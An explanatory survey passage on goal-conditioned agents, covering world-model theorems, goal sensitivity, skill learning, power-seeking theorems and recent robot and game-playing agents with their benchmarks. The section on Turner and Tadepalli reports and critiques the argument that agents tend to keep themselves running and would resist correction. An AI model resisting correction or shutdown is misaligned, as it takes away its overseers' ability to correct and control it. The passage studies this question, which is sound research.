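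| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more than k |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | more than k |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | at most k |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most k |

A perfect robot switches from flashing to whistling at k = 3, so the person estimates the probability as 3/10. A robot with δ = 0.5 may take any bet that is at least half as good as the better one. At k = 2 and k = 3 both bets meet this standard, so the robot could switch at 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4. More pushes narrow this range. Ten pushes correspond to a depth of 21, with one condition for the first action and two for each push. The first of these two is that the robot gets to the door and pushes it, and the second is that the door then opens or stays shut.

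Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the complete model. The person needs only the robot's choices, not its weights or internal activity. But the number of probabilities grows quickly. A world with 10,000 states and four actions has 400 million, the same as the number of entries in Kaelbling's table of distances.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version on a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, ten agents for each amount. With 500 steps, the average error of the recovered probabilities was 0.171 with goals of depth 10 and 0.155 at depth 600. With 10,000 steps, the error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.034 at depth 50, then levelled off at 0.031.

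That last figure probably reflects the agents' own limited experience more than a weakness of the method. In 10,000 random steps an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times, and estimating a probability of 0.2 by counting outcomes over 100 trials typically gives an error of about 0.03.

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's bound didn't apply to any of them. The procedure still worked because the agents did well on average. This is encouraging, since real agents also fail completely at some tasks. But these agents were model-based, meaning that each one learned a table of transition probabilities and planned with it. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model known to be there, but not that a model-free network contains one.

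### Why one-step agents escape

An agent whose goals concern only the next state can act optimally without knowing any transition probability, because it only has to know which action is better. If pushing a door opens it more often than pulling does, the agent should push, whether the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6 or 0.2 and 0.1. A bet on how often the door will open requires the agent to compare a probability with a number, such as three openings in ten.

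Richens and colleagues prove this with an extreme case. If every action has the same effect, every choice is optimal, so the agent's choices are compatible with any probabilities and can't be used to estimate them, even roughly.

The main bound does not cover the most common goals in the experiments described so far. "Eventually reach this position" has depth 1, even though it can take many steps, and the bound's formula divides by zero at n = 1. In a finite world where every state is reachable, an agent that moves at random will eventually reach any position, so success without a time limit requires no knowledge. Experiments avoid this problem with time limits or discounting, neither of which is part of the theorem.

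### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that choose at random. The person now checks which first action is more likely, and δ has to be below 0.5. Otherwise an agent could toss a fair coin for every bet, meet the standard and reveal nothing. With m attempts per bet, and so a depth of 2m + 1, the error is at most

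√( 2P(1−P)L/m ) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = ln[ 2(1−δ)/(1−2δ) ].

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this gives 0.12 at depth 101 and 0.03 at depth 1,001, somewhat worse than the 0.07 and 0.02 for deterministic agents.

The same bound holds when the agent sees only part of the state, or none of it. The goals have no deadline, so even a blind agent wandering at random will eventually reach the states it needs to, as often as necessary. Its first decision is still the only one that matters, and to make it well the agent must know the odds. The goals also refer to the true state of the world, so the agent can succeed without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if goals refer to what the agent observes, and that it might fail if slow success counted for less. The extension is therefore much less relevant than it sounds to a robot with a poor camera and a time limit.

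Another of Cifuentes's theorems needs far simpler bets, which makes the original result more plausible. The agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. With the stiff door, a single opening (0.3) is less likely than three failures in a row (0.7³, or 0.34) but more likely than four (0.24). If the robot chooses correctly both times, the probability must lie between 0.276 and 0.318. Richens and colleagues used bets of this type in their experiment. Cifuentes proves that the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, which for deep goals is faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

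### What "contains a world model" means

The theorem shows that a policy contains enough information to work out the transition probabilities, so an agent that learns the policy acquires at least that much knowledge. It doesn't follow that the agent has a separate part that predicts the future, or uses predictions to plan. A huge list of the right first action for every bet would satisfy the theorem without predicting anything. Conversely, an agent could have an excellent model but plan badly with it, and the procedure would then return poor estimates. Richens and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't show how an agent uses its model.

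They claim that there is "no model-free path to general agents" and that this removes a key reason for using model-free methods. The second claim seems too strong. Model-free training may be a good way to acquire the knowledge, and may still be easier than building an explicit model and planning with it.

The theorem gives interpretability researchers a reason to look for a world model in an agent's network, since whatever determines the network's choices must be somewhere in its weights. The theorem doesn't imply that the model is in one place or easy to read. The model should be easier to find in forward-backward representations, because their training explicitly builds a model of future state visits.

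The result also implies that no agent can meet the standard on long tasks of this kind in a world too unpredictable to model. And it covers only new goals in the same world. If a lamp and a fan always come on together, an agent can predict both and achieve any goal that involves them without knowing whether the lamp's circuit powers the fan. It needs to know this only if someone changes the wiring. Richens and colleagues combine their theorem with an earlier one by Richens and Everitt to conclude that adapting to changed worlds requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. This is another reason to value tests in new layouts over tests with new goals in a familiar maze.

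The main practical doubt is whether real agents meet the assumption of competence. None of the agents described so far practised betting on how often an event, such as a door opening, will happen. Richens and colleagues mention several recent agents that accept arbitrary goals in the same formal language, and these would be a much better test than agents that already plan with a model.

### Three meanings of "reach the goal"

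Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*, identify three common ways to score an agent on a goal:

- With a persistent goal, the agent earns a reward at every step it spends at the goal, and later rewards count for less.
- With exact timing, it has to be at the goal at step K.
- With an opportunity window, it has to arrive at some point within K steps, and earlier arrival may count for more.

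They prove that these can require different behaviour in the same world. In their example, an agent has to cross a river. It can walk to a bridge and be across after three steps, or try to jump, with a low chance of success and no second attempt. Suppose a jump from the starting point succeeds 8 per cent of the time, and a jump from one step further along succeeds 10 per cent. The discount is γ = 0.5, K is 2, and an agent that gets across stays there. The table gives the score of each plan.

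| Plan | Persistent goal | At the goal at step 2 | Within 2 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump at once | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Walk one step, then jump | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Walk over the bridge | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Each meaning of the goal has a different best plan. The bridge is certain to work, so it is best when there is no deadline, but it is too slow for the two versions that have one. When the agent must arrive at an exact time, arriving early earns nothing extra, so it should take the better jump. When it can arrive at any time within a window, the discount makes the immediate jump preferable.

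The conflict matters less in many benchmarks. If actions are deterministic, the shortest path is best both for a persistent goal and for a window. If the agent can also wait wherever it is, a single policy can be optimal for both exact timing and an undiscounted window. The river creates a conflict because the agent has to trade speed against reliability.

These agreements assume that a goal specifies the complete state, but real goals often specify only part of it, as with the survival-learning humanoid that fell over on arrival. In the theorem, arriving upright and arriving in mid-fall would be different goals. When the goal is only a position, both count as success, and the fastest way to arrive may make it hard to stay there. Modirshanechi and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet cover goals that leave out part of the state, such as velocity.

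Learning methods also tend to assume one definition of success. Contrastive learning, for example, relies on the persistent definition, while hindsight replay comes close to exact timing when it relabels an episode with its final state. A method can therefore do badly on a benchmark because the benchmark defines success differently, and comparing success rates won't reveal this.

### Goal sensitivity

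To measure how much a command matters, Modirshanechi and colleagues compare an agent's score on a goal when it receives the right command with its score on the same goal when it receives a random one. With N possible goals, the goal sensitivity is

C = (1/N²) Σ_g Σ_g′ [ J(π_g, g) − J(π_g′, g) ],

where J(π_g′, g) is the score on goal g of an agent commanded to reach g′.

Take a house with four rooms and a rule that the agent must be in the right room at step K. The agent succeeds 70 per cent of the time. Whatever its command, it ends up in exactly one room, so its chances over the four rooms add up to 1. With a random command, it is therefore in the right room a quarter of the time on average, and C is 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45. An agent that always goes to the kitchen succeeds 25 per cent of the time and has a sensitivity of zero. In general,

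J = C + 1/N

for exact timing and for persistent goals, where J is the average score with the right command. An agent can improve its average score only by becoming more sensitive to its commands.

This is close to a formal definition of controllability, and it explains why a success rate can be good evidence of controllability. The same arithmetic applies to Ren and colleagues' test with nine pairings of object and container, provided that each trial can satisfy only one pairing. DISC's success rate of 86.4 per cent then implies a sensitivity of at least 0.75, and Octo's 78.5 per cent implies at least 0.67.

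The equation also shows that C adds no information beyond the success rate if C is just J minus a constant. An agent that fails because it misunderstood the command can have the same sensitivity as one that understood the command but failed to carry it out.

The equation doesn't hold for opportunity windows, where an agent can achieve many goals in one episode. Without a discount, an ant that ran through all six cells of its maze regardless of its command would score 1 but have a sensitivity of 0, because it would reach every goal under any command. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that the score is always at least N/(N−1) times the sensitivity. High sensitivity therefore guarantees a good score, but the ant shows that the converse is false. Benchmarks that end an episode on arrival should therefore also report how often the agent reaches a goal when given the command for a different one.

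The environment also limits sensitivity, regardless of training. If actions have deterministic results and the agent can be in any of 30 out of 100 states at step K, the best possible score is 0.30 and the best possible sensitivity is 0.29.

### When diverse skills help

Mutual-information skill learning trains an agent before anyone gives it goals. The agent receives a random code z, which selects a skill, and training favours behaviour from which an observer could work out the code. The objective is the mutual information

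I(Z;S′) = H(Z) − H(Z|S′),

where H measures uncertainty in bits and S′ is the part of the behaviour that the observer sees. With four equally likely skills, the observer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. If each skill ends in a different corner of a room, the final position removes all of it, and the information is 2 bits. If two skills end in one corner and two in another, it is 1 bit. Later, a person or a program assigns a skill to each goal.

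Modirshanechi and colleagues explain why skills that are easy to tell apart should be useful for reaching goals. They treat the commanded goal as a message and the agent's behaviour as the signal that carries it. If the agent usually ends up where it was told to go, an observer can guess the command from its final position. In the four-room house, a success rate of 70 per cent means that the final room carries between 0.64 and 1.4 bits of information about the command. Conversely, if the final room carries at least 1.4 bits, the agent must succeed at least 70 per cent of the time.

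The reverse inference also requires that the agent does at least as well on each goal with the right command as with any other. Otherwise, an agent could reliably go to the kitchen when told "bedroom" and to the bedroom when told "kitchen". Its behaviour would carry plenty of information about the command, but the agent would fail every time. Diverse skills therefore don't guarantee that the agent does what the command says, because someone still has to match skills to goals correctly.

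The observer also has to look at the feature of the trajectory that matters for the type of goal. For exact timing, this is the state at step K. For a persistent goal, it is the state at a random future time, with earlier times more likely. If training instead rewards different routes, the agent could learn four routes around a building that all end at the same door. An observer who watches the whole route could then identify every skill perfectly, but the sensitivity for exact timing would be zero. For opportunity windows, the analysis suggests using a list of the times when the agent first reached each state. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe this as new to skill learning, and their general guarantee for it runs only from sensitivity to information.

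Skills can go unused even when they are well matched. If an agent learns 100 distinct skills but later goals use only 5, the diversity achieved in training is a poor guide to its performance. Checking how evenly the goals use the skills would detect this with little extra work. The bounds also assume a finite number of states, so for physical robots they can help in choosing an objective but do not guarantee success.

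### What most settings have in common

An agent that obeys many commands can produce many outcomes, but some kinds of outcome may follow from far more commands than others. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) studies this with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can finish at a cherry or an apple. The agent's setting τ assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes in one of six possible orders, and the agent picks the outcome with the highest value.

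| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Outcome chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |

Pac-Man survives in four of the six settings. If a setting leads to the ghost, swapping the values of ghost and cherry gives a setting that leads to the cherry, and swapping the values of ghost and apple gives one that leads to the apple. Each setting that leads to death therefore corresponds to two that lead to survival, and no survival setting corresponds to more than one that leads to death.

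The theorem generalises this count. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. A decision-maker is n-fold retargetable from A to B if, for every setting that favours A, n rearrangements produce settings that favour B. The new settings must all be allowed and all be different. For such a decision-maker, at least n times as many rearrangements of any setting favour B as favour A.

The theorem doesn't require the agent to maximise anything. Turner and Tadepalli also describe a decision-maker with a dial numbered 1 to 6, which picks the ghost at 1 and survival at every other number. It is five-fold retargetable, although survival includes only two outcomes. The tendency therefore depends on how settings lead to decisions. Tendencies usually arise because one set of outcomes is larger, but a dial that picked survival at 1 and the ghost at every other number would favour the ghost. A decision-maker that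 always picks the ghost isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Survival is linked to power because an agent that can still act can usually bring about more outcomes than one that can't. Most settings therefore favour actions that keep the agent running and leave its options open.

Turner and Tadepalli apply this to Montezuma's Revenge, a game about exploring a temple full of traps. If the reward depends on what is on the screen after 1,000 steps, far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so an agent that maximises this reward will leave the room under most settings of the reward. A learning agent's behaviour also depends on how well it explores. Deep Q-learning never gets out of the first room in this setting, so changing its reward can't make it leave. A better learner might know about a key in the first room and a sword three rooms away. It stays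 if the key is worth more, and swapping the two values makes it leave. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable, and so to show stronger tendencies of this kind. That is plausible, but their analysis of the game is partly informal.

The tendency also depends on whether the settings assign values to moves or to final outcomes. Suppose Pac-Man had five possible first moves and only one avoided death. A fatal move would be best under four out of five settings that assign values to moves, but the safe move would be best under most settings that assign values to final outcomes.

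### Users do not pick goals at random

The theorem is about the number of settings, which gives a probability only if the settings are about equally likely. They may not be, because people choose goals for a reason. If a user picked each of the two ghost settings 45 per cent of the time and each of the other four 2.5 per cent of the time, Pac-Man would die in 90 per cent of games, even though four of the six settings favour survival.

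The theorem partly accounts for this, because it requires the rearranged settings to be allowed. If nobody would ever rank the apple first, two of the six settings are excluded. Two of the remaining four lead to the ghost and two to the cherry, so there is no longer a tendency towards survival. The theorem can therefore account for which goals are possible, but not for how often people choose each one.

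In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) draws the strongest conclusion from such theorems. He argues that an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction" because most possible goals conflict with human ones. This inference needs a probability distribution over the goals agents will actually have, which the theorems don't provide.

There are two reasonable replies to the objection. One is that ordinary, carefully chosen goals often favour staying operational too, because a robot that has shut down can't deliver a parcel. This is a good argument, but it rests on what those goals require, and the count adds little to it. The other is that an agent may learn a different goal from the one its designers intended, so their care in choosing a goal would not protect them. But training doesn't pick goals at random either, and Turner and Tadepalli only speculate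 that different rewards would give an agent different internal goals.

The theorem is most useful when people know very little about an agent's goal. It then gives them a reason to expect the agent to keep its options open, much as someone who doesn't know Pac-Man's setting should bet that he will go right. When people choose the goal and can check that the agent is pursuing it, the goal is much better evidence of what the agent will do.

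The theorem also doesn't imply that agents disobey. Pac-Man is perfectly controlled in the example, since he goes exactly where his setting sends him in all six settings. The theorem doesn't require control either. A decision-maker that ignores its setting and picks one of the three outcomes at random also counts as retargetable, because it survives two times out of three in every setting.

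## Large instruction-following agents in virtual worlds and on robots

A theorem about agents that succeed at many goals doesn't explain how to build one. Companies with large budgets have mostly tried the obvious method, which is to train a single policy on as many tasks and places as they can afford. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the objective as

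max_π E_{e,g} [ Σ_t r_g(s_t, a_t) ], with a_t drawn from π(·|h_t, g).

Here e is the environment, such as a particular kitchen or video game, r_g is the reward for task g, and h_t is everything the agent has observed and done so far in the episode. Unlike the usual goal-conditioned average, this one covers many environments as well as many goals, and the policy receives the history instead of the current state, because earlier events can show an agent how an unfamiliar environment works. A test can therefore use tasks, environments or both that were held out of training, and a test on robots can also use a held-out body. An agent that handles one of these kinds of novelty may still fail at another.

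### Tasks by the million

In 2021 DeepMind built XLand, a simulated 3D world in which a program generates the terrain and the games. Each goal is a condition on objects and players, such as having a purple sphere next to a yellow pyramid, and the agent receives it as input along with its view of the world. The final agents had practised about 3.4 million different tasks by reinforcement learning, without human demonstrations. They were trained in generations, each starting by copying the best agent from the previous one.

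*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) measures progress by percentiles of the score instead of the average. An agent that gets half the achievable score on every task has the same average as one that gets the full score on half the tasks and nothing on the rest. On their worst tenth of tasks, however, the first agent scores 50 per cent and the second scores 0. The XLand agents did well by this stricter standard, failing completely on only a small percentage of held-out tasks, which people couldn't do either. But an agent needs only a nonzero score to avoid complete failure, and the held-out tasks combined the same sorts of objects and relations as the training tasks.

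DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA) followed in 2023, trained in a version of XLand where objects can turn into other objects when they touch. The rules for this change from task to task, and the agent may have to discover them. AdA gets several attempts at each task and remembers the earlier ones, so it can use its first attempt to find out what happens when a pyramid touches a sphere and later attempts to earn the reward. Its weights stay fixed during the test, so all the adaptation comes from the history h. On held-out tasks it improved within a few minutes, about as quickly as people did. AdA is better evidence of generality than the earlier XLand agents because new rules make some memorised behaviour useless. Both were still limited to a world of simple shapes, and neither could take commands in ordinary language.

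### Video games on instruction

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) replaced the formal goals with ordinary language and the generated playground with commercial video games. The DeepMind team trained Gemini Flash-Lite, a small general-purpose language model that also processes images, to read an instruction, watch the screen and output text that a program converts into key presses and mouse movements. Most of the training data came from people playing in ten virtual worlds, seven of them commercial games such as No Man's Sky and Valheim.

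The team collected instructions for the recordings in two main ways. Some players roamed freely and described afterwards what they had done. This is relabelling in words, since the description fits the behaviour but the player wasn't following it as an instruction. Other players worked in pairs, with one carrying out the other's live instructions, so the instructions caused the actions. The team then used reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check, some of which had extra rewards for following instructions.

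In the games it had trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and nearly as often as experienced human players. But every task had a time limit, sometimes only three seconds, and people often ran out of time. They did better when the team removed the limits. SIMA 2 was close to human level at interacting with things and managing objects, but further behind at fighting and gathering resources.

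The scoring was stricter than in most of the maze experiments. For some tasks the result had to last several seconds, and for others the agent had to stop acting once it had finished.

All these tests started from saved positions that were absent from the training data, but the menus, maps and items were familiar. The SIMA Team set a harder test by holding out entire games, including Minecraft and ASKA, a Viking survival game released in 2024. The Minecraft test had 50 tasks, each with 15 random starting worlds. For these held-out games, the team claims only that SIMA 2 can perform non-trivial tasks in new environments. ASKA is the cleaner test of the two because Gemini had already learned a great deal about Minecraft from the web, even though SIMA 2 had not been trained to play it.

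SIMA 2 more clearly improves on SIMA 1 in the range of commands it can follow. SIMA 1 learned language from scratch and understood only the vocabulary of its gameplay recordings. SIMA 2 can follow instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although all its gameplay instructions were in English. When told to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it walked to the red house. These are examples without success rates, but the goal encoders in earlier experiments could not do this. The meaning of the commands came from pretraining on text and images, and the gameplay data only had to connect that meaning to the controls.

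### Robots that learn from demonstrations

Vision-language-action models apply the same method to robots. The design goes back to RT-2. According to *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026), Google researchers built RT-2 by further training an existing vision-language model on 130,000 robot demonstrations. It took a camera image and an instruction and returned the position and rotation of the gripper. The largest version had 55 billion weights and could issue only one to three commands a second.

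Later models were trained on more varied data. The company Physical Intelligence trained π0.5, released in 2025, on about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing housework in about 100 homes, along with recordings from other robots and material from the web. It then tested whether the robot could follow instructions to tidy kitchens and bedrooms in new homes, although these types of task were already in the training data.

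π0.5 did much better on Ren and colleagues' book placements than in Chen and colleagues' tests of steerable policies, so no single success rate describes it. A successor, π*0.6, also learned from its own attempts and from human corrections. Its training data labelled actions as better or worse than expected, and at run time the command includes the "better" label, so a command can specify quality as well as the task. Physical Intelligence reported that this method more than doubled the rate at which the robot completed some of its hardest tasks, such as making espresso.

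Google DeepMind's current system divides the work between two models. Gemini Robotics ER interprets the instruction, plans the steps and tracks progress, while a vision-language-action model moves the body. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, July 2026) gives the example of a humanoid that, given the instruction "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf", walks to the table, picks up the can and carries it to the shelf. A smaller version of the movement model could learn to control a new two-armed robot, with different sensors and proportions, from a few hours of data and typically fewer than 200 examples. This transfer to new bodies is impressive, but it isn't zero-shot, and Parada reports no success rates.

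The next version, Gemini Robotics 2.5, came out in November 2026, and this time Google DeepMind published figures. Across more than 200 tasks, success rose by 30 to 100 per cent relative to the earlier model, depending on the type of task. These relative gains are hard to interpret without the starting points, since a rise from 20 to 26 per cent and one from 70 to 91 are both gains of 30 per cent. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives before-and-after success rates for individual tasks: closing a toolbox lid went from 0 to 93 per cent, taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table from 29 to 75, and sweeping rubbish into a dustpan from 0 to 52. Only the toolbox result comes near the reliability needed to chain ten skills together.

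The best-known figure is a 96 per cent success rate in a proof of concept on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid called Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them in sorted containers. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind has not disclosed the number of trials, how long the task took or the pace of the line.

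The 96 per cent success rate is hard to interpret without the number of trials. If the robot succeeded 24 times out of 25, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80 to almost 100 per cent. If it succeeded 960 times out of 1,000, the range narrows to about 95 to 97. It also matters whether the rate refers to single brackets. If it does, and a container needs ten, the robot would fill only about two containers in three without a mistake. In either case, the result is evidence of reliability on one narrow job in a real factory, which the field badly needed. It provides almost no evidence of generality, because picking brackets was the robot's assigned task.

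### Language models that move the robot themselves

All these systems learned from recordings of robots or of people at a keyboard. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model, and people soon connected it to robot arms. Earlier language models had mostly made plans for a separate policy to carry out. Williams reports that Astra can specify the exact positions the gripper should move through, and that it briefly led the robot-control benchmark RoboDojo, ahead of π0.5.

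A language model used this way does without the robot demonstrations, but it is still a goal-conditioned policy. The instruction is g, the conversation and camera images so far are h, and the output is the next movement. It can also take a goal in forms that nobody prepared it for. In one demonstration described in 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), researchers gave Astra a video of a person doing a new task, and the robot arm did the task on its first attempt.

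In the same article, Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. The mean success rate of 52.5 per cent hides this difference. The puzzle task requires accurate contact and control of force, and a model that looks, thinks and then moves gets little feedback while it is fitting the piece.

Progress since then has been very fast. The robotics company XDOF tests models on a real two-armed robot, with 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), average success rose from 19.6 per cent with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. With 480 attempts, chance can't explain a gain that large. The newer model also tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed before. Earlier models had failed at the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts.

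Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from several benchmarks into one index, much like a chess rating. A model with a 400-point lead over another has odds of 10 to 1 of scoring higher on the same benchmark. In November 2026, language models held the top two places, ahead of every model designed for robots. GPT-6.2 Astra would have odds of about 100 to 1 of outscoring π0, the leader two years earlier.

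Such odds show how models compare with each other, not how well they do the job. A model that completes 10 per cent of tasks will reliably outscore one that completes 1 per cent. On the hardest real-robot tasks in one of Playground's benchmarks, the top language model finished only about one in ten. Counting failed attempts, each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost about $115, or about three minutes and $11.50 per attempt.

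Playground calculates that the model would finish nine in ten of these tasks within a year if the pace since September holds, and about a quarter if progress returns to its two-year trend. The faster projection depends heavily on two models released eight days apart, which account for most of the recent rise. Even the slower trend would more than double the success rate.

### Sixty-one episodes out of a hundred

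Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a broader test in simulation. The robot was a Unitree G1, the humanoid that BFM-Zero controls, with three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a language model had five practice episodes, from which it could keep only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, such as the melody to play or the shelf to fill. Like AdA, the models adapted to each task without changes to their weights.

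GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra's total gives a very different impression when it is broken down.

| Tasks | GPT-6.2 Astra's successes |
|---|---|
| Toy piano, abacus, conveyor, walking to a goal | 40 of 40 |
| Chess, box to shelf, dishwasher, pour-over coffee, watering plants | 21 of 50 |
| Laundry | 0 of 10 |

No model got any item into the washing machine, and in 90 episodes across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack. A person could rely on this robot to play melodies, but not to do laundry.

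The split also makes the 61 per cent a fairly precise measurement of these ten tasks but a rough guide to any others. If someone reran the same tasks in new scenes, the standard error would be at most 3.5 points, because the outcome of half the tasks hardly ever changes. It would rise to at least 11 points with ten different tasks of similar variety, because the result depends so much on which tasks are chosen. Comparing the 61 per cent with 96 per cent in the Mercedes-Benz factory or 41.2 on XDOF's robot would be meaningless, since the tasks have almost nothing in common.

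Artificial Analysis' headline score for Astra is different again, at 71.0, because it gives partial credit for partly completed episodes. Partial credit is useful for tracking progress on hard tasks, but a partly completed task, such as a half-loaded dishwasher, may be of no use to the user.

Some of the successes are good evidence of controllability as well as skill. The melody and the sum to show on the abacus differed from scene to scene, so a robot that ignored its instructions would almost never have succeeded at those tasks. Success at the dishwasher task is much weaker evidence of controllability, because a robot could guess what to do from the scene alone. An overall success rate combines both kinds of task.

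### Do robots still need trained skills?

Training a family of robot skills may seem like wasted effort if general-purpose language models can outscore policies trained on thousands of hours of demonstrations. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports a small test by the data company Toloka in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a two-armed robot directly from visual input and succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts at choosing and handling objects. On an easier version of the test, where it had to select from a list of predefined motions using text descriptions, it succeeded in only 25 per cent. The text descriptions may have contributed as much to the lower score as the predefined motions. But the result is consistent with work on steerable policies, where a planner did worse when limited to a short list of subtasks, which suggests that a fixed library of skills can hold back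 a capable controller.

One reason not to go further than that is that the newest language models may have had robot training. Playground compared 21 models and found that those better at coding are usually better at controlling robots, as you would expect when they do it by writing code. GPT-6.2 Astra is 382 points above that trend, equivalent to multiplying its odds by nine, and general intelligence scores don't explain the gap either. Playground believes that companies are fine-tuning their models for robots, though public results can't confirm it. If so, the leading language models are also, in part, trained robot policies, and their results show that broad pretraining helps enormously, but not that robot data are unnecessary.

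The other reason is speed, since Astra pauses for seconds at a time to think about its next movement and a falling robot can't wait. 机器之心 reports that when Astra directly controlled a walking four-legged robot, which needed 50 commands a second, it kept going for only five seconds. With robot arms, a standard program turned Astra's gripper positions into joint angles. Anthropic found that earlier models mostly failed in tests when they had to drive the joints themselves but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. A humanoid that walks to its goal every time must likewise have a trained policy or a program that runs faster than a language model to keep it upright.

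Language models can also write skills for themselves. In the humanoid test, a model can practise pressing one key of the toy piano and save a program that takes the position of any key and returns the arm movements to press it. This is a parameterised skill in the 2012 sense, except that the agent wrote it after five practice episodes instead of fitting it to dozens of solved examples. Agents still need reusable skills, but there is now less reason for people to choose them in advance and collect demonstrations of each. Writing a program works best when the solution is easy to describe in geometry, as with piano keys and abacus beads. Learning from recorded movement is still more promising for tasks with no obvious formula, such as gathering up a heap of laundry.

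Researchers disagree about whether a single large model will be enough to run a robot. Williams quotes Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, who thinks one large model could both reason and move well, and Zeyu Shen of Princeton, who expects robots to keep a small model on board because Astra is too slow, too large and too dependent on a connection. Williams also expects roboticists to use Astra to produce simulated environments and training data. A slow, expensive model could then work out how to do a task, and a small, fast policy could learn from its recordings and repeat the task thousands of times.

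## Tests that change the instruction or the scene

A robot can succeed at a familiar task without using its instruction. To test for this, researchers change the instruction or the scene so that a different action is correct, then check whether the robot's behaviour changes to match.

*Language2Drive* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving systems that take instructions from passengers, makes each test a pair of runs with the same map, traffic, history and random seed. In one run the passenger asks the car to turn left, and in the other to go straight on. A system that ignores the passenger does the same thing both times, so it fails at least one run. *LA4VLA* (2026) instead keeps a short instruction fixed, such as one to lower an object, and removes the camera image or replaces it with a conflicting one. If the predicted movement then changes direction, the policy was probably relying on the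 image.

Many robustness tests change the instruction or the scene in ways that leave the old action correct. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) calls these changes "nuisance" and changes that require a new action "counterfactual". A policy can pass any number of nuisance tests by repeating a familiar movement.

### When the scene gives away the task

People usually record robot demonstrations by repeating one task in a fixed scene. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the instruction matters in such data by training a vision-language-action model that never received one. On 24 simulated kitchen tasks, this model succeeded in 44.6 per cent of attempts, compared with 47.8 per cent for a model that received the instruction.

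They repeated the test on LIBERO, which has four sets of ten simulated household tasks.

| LIBERO set | Success with the instruction (%) | Success without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 |
| Object | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| Long | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 |

In the Spatial, Object and Long sets, each scene has only one task. The ten Goal tasks share one scene, so a policy without an instruction can only guess which task to do, and 9.8 per cent is about what chance would give.

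Lian and colleagues explain this with a bound on how much information the action a can carry about the instruction l beyond what the image v already provides:

I(l; a | v) ≤ H(l | v).

If the image leaves ten equally likely tasks, the right-hand side is 3.3 bits. If the image leaves only one, the right-hand side is zero, so training does nothing to make the policy use the instruction. Researchers call the resulting tendency to infer the task from the scene a vision shortcut.

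A model trained without instructions shows that the benchmark doesn't require them, but not that ordinary models ignore them. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *When Vision Overrides Language* by removing the instruction from models trained with it. Average success on LIBERO fell from 97 to 69 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT (a later version of OpenVLA), from 97 to 52 for π0.5, and from 94 to 19 for π0. The models evidently depend on the instruction to very different degrees, though part of the drop may be because an empty instruction is unfamiliar input.

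Fang and colleagues then built LIBERO-CF, a benchmark of 50 new tasks that can be done in LIBERO's scenes. It measures how often the robot touches the object named in the instruction, completes the new task, and completes the scene's original task instead. π0.5 touched the right object in 30.8 per cent of episodes and completed the new task in 13.2 per cent, but it completed the original task in 60.9 per cent. OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 0.4 per cent and the original task in 78.6 per cent.

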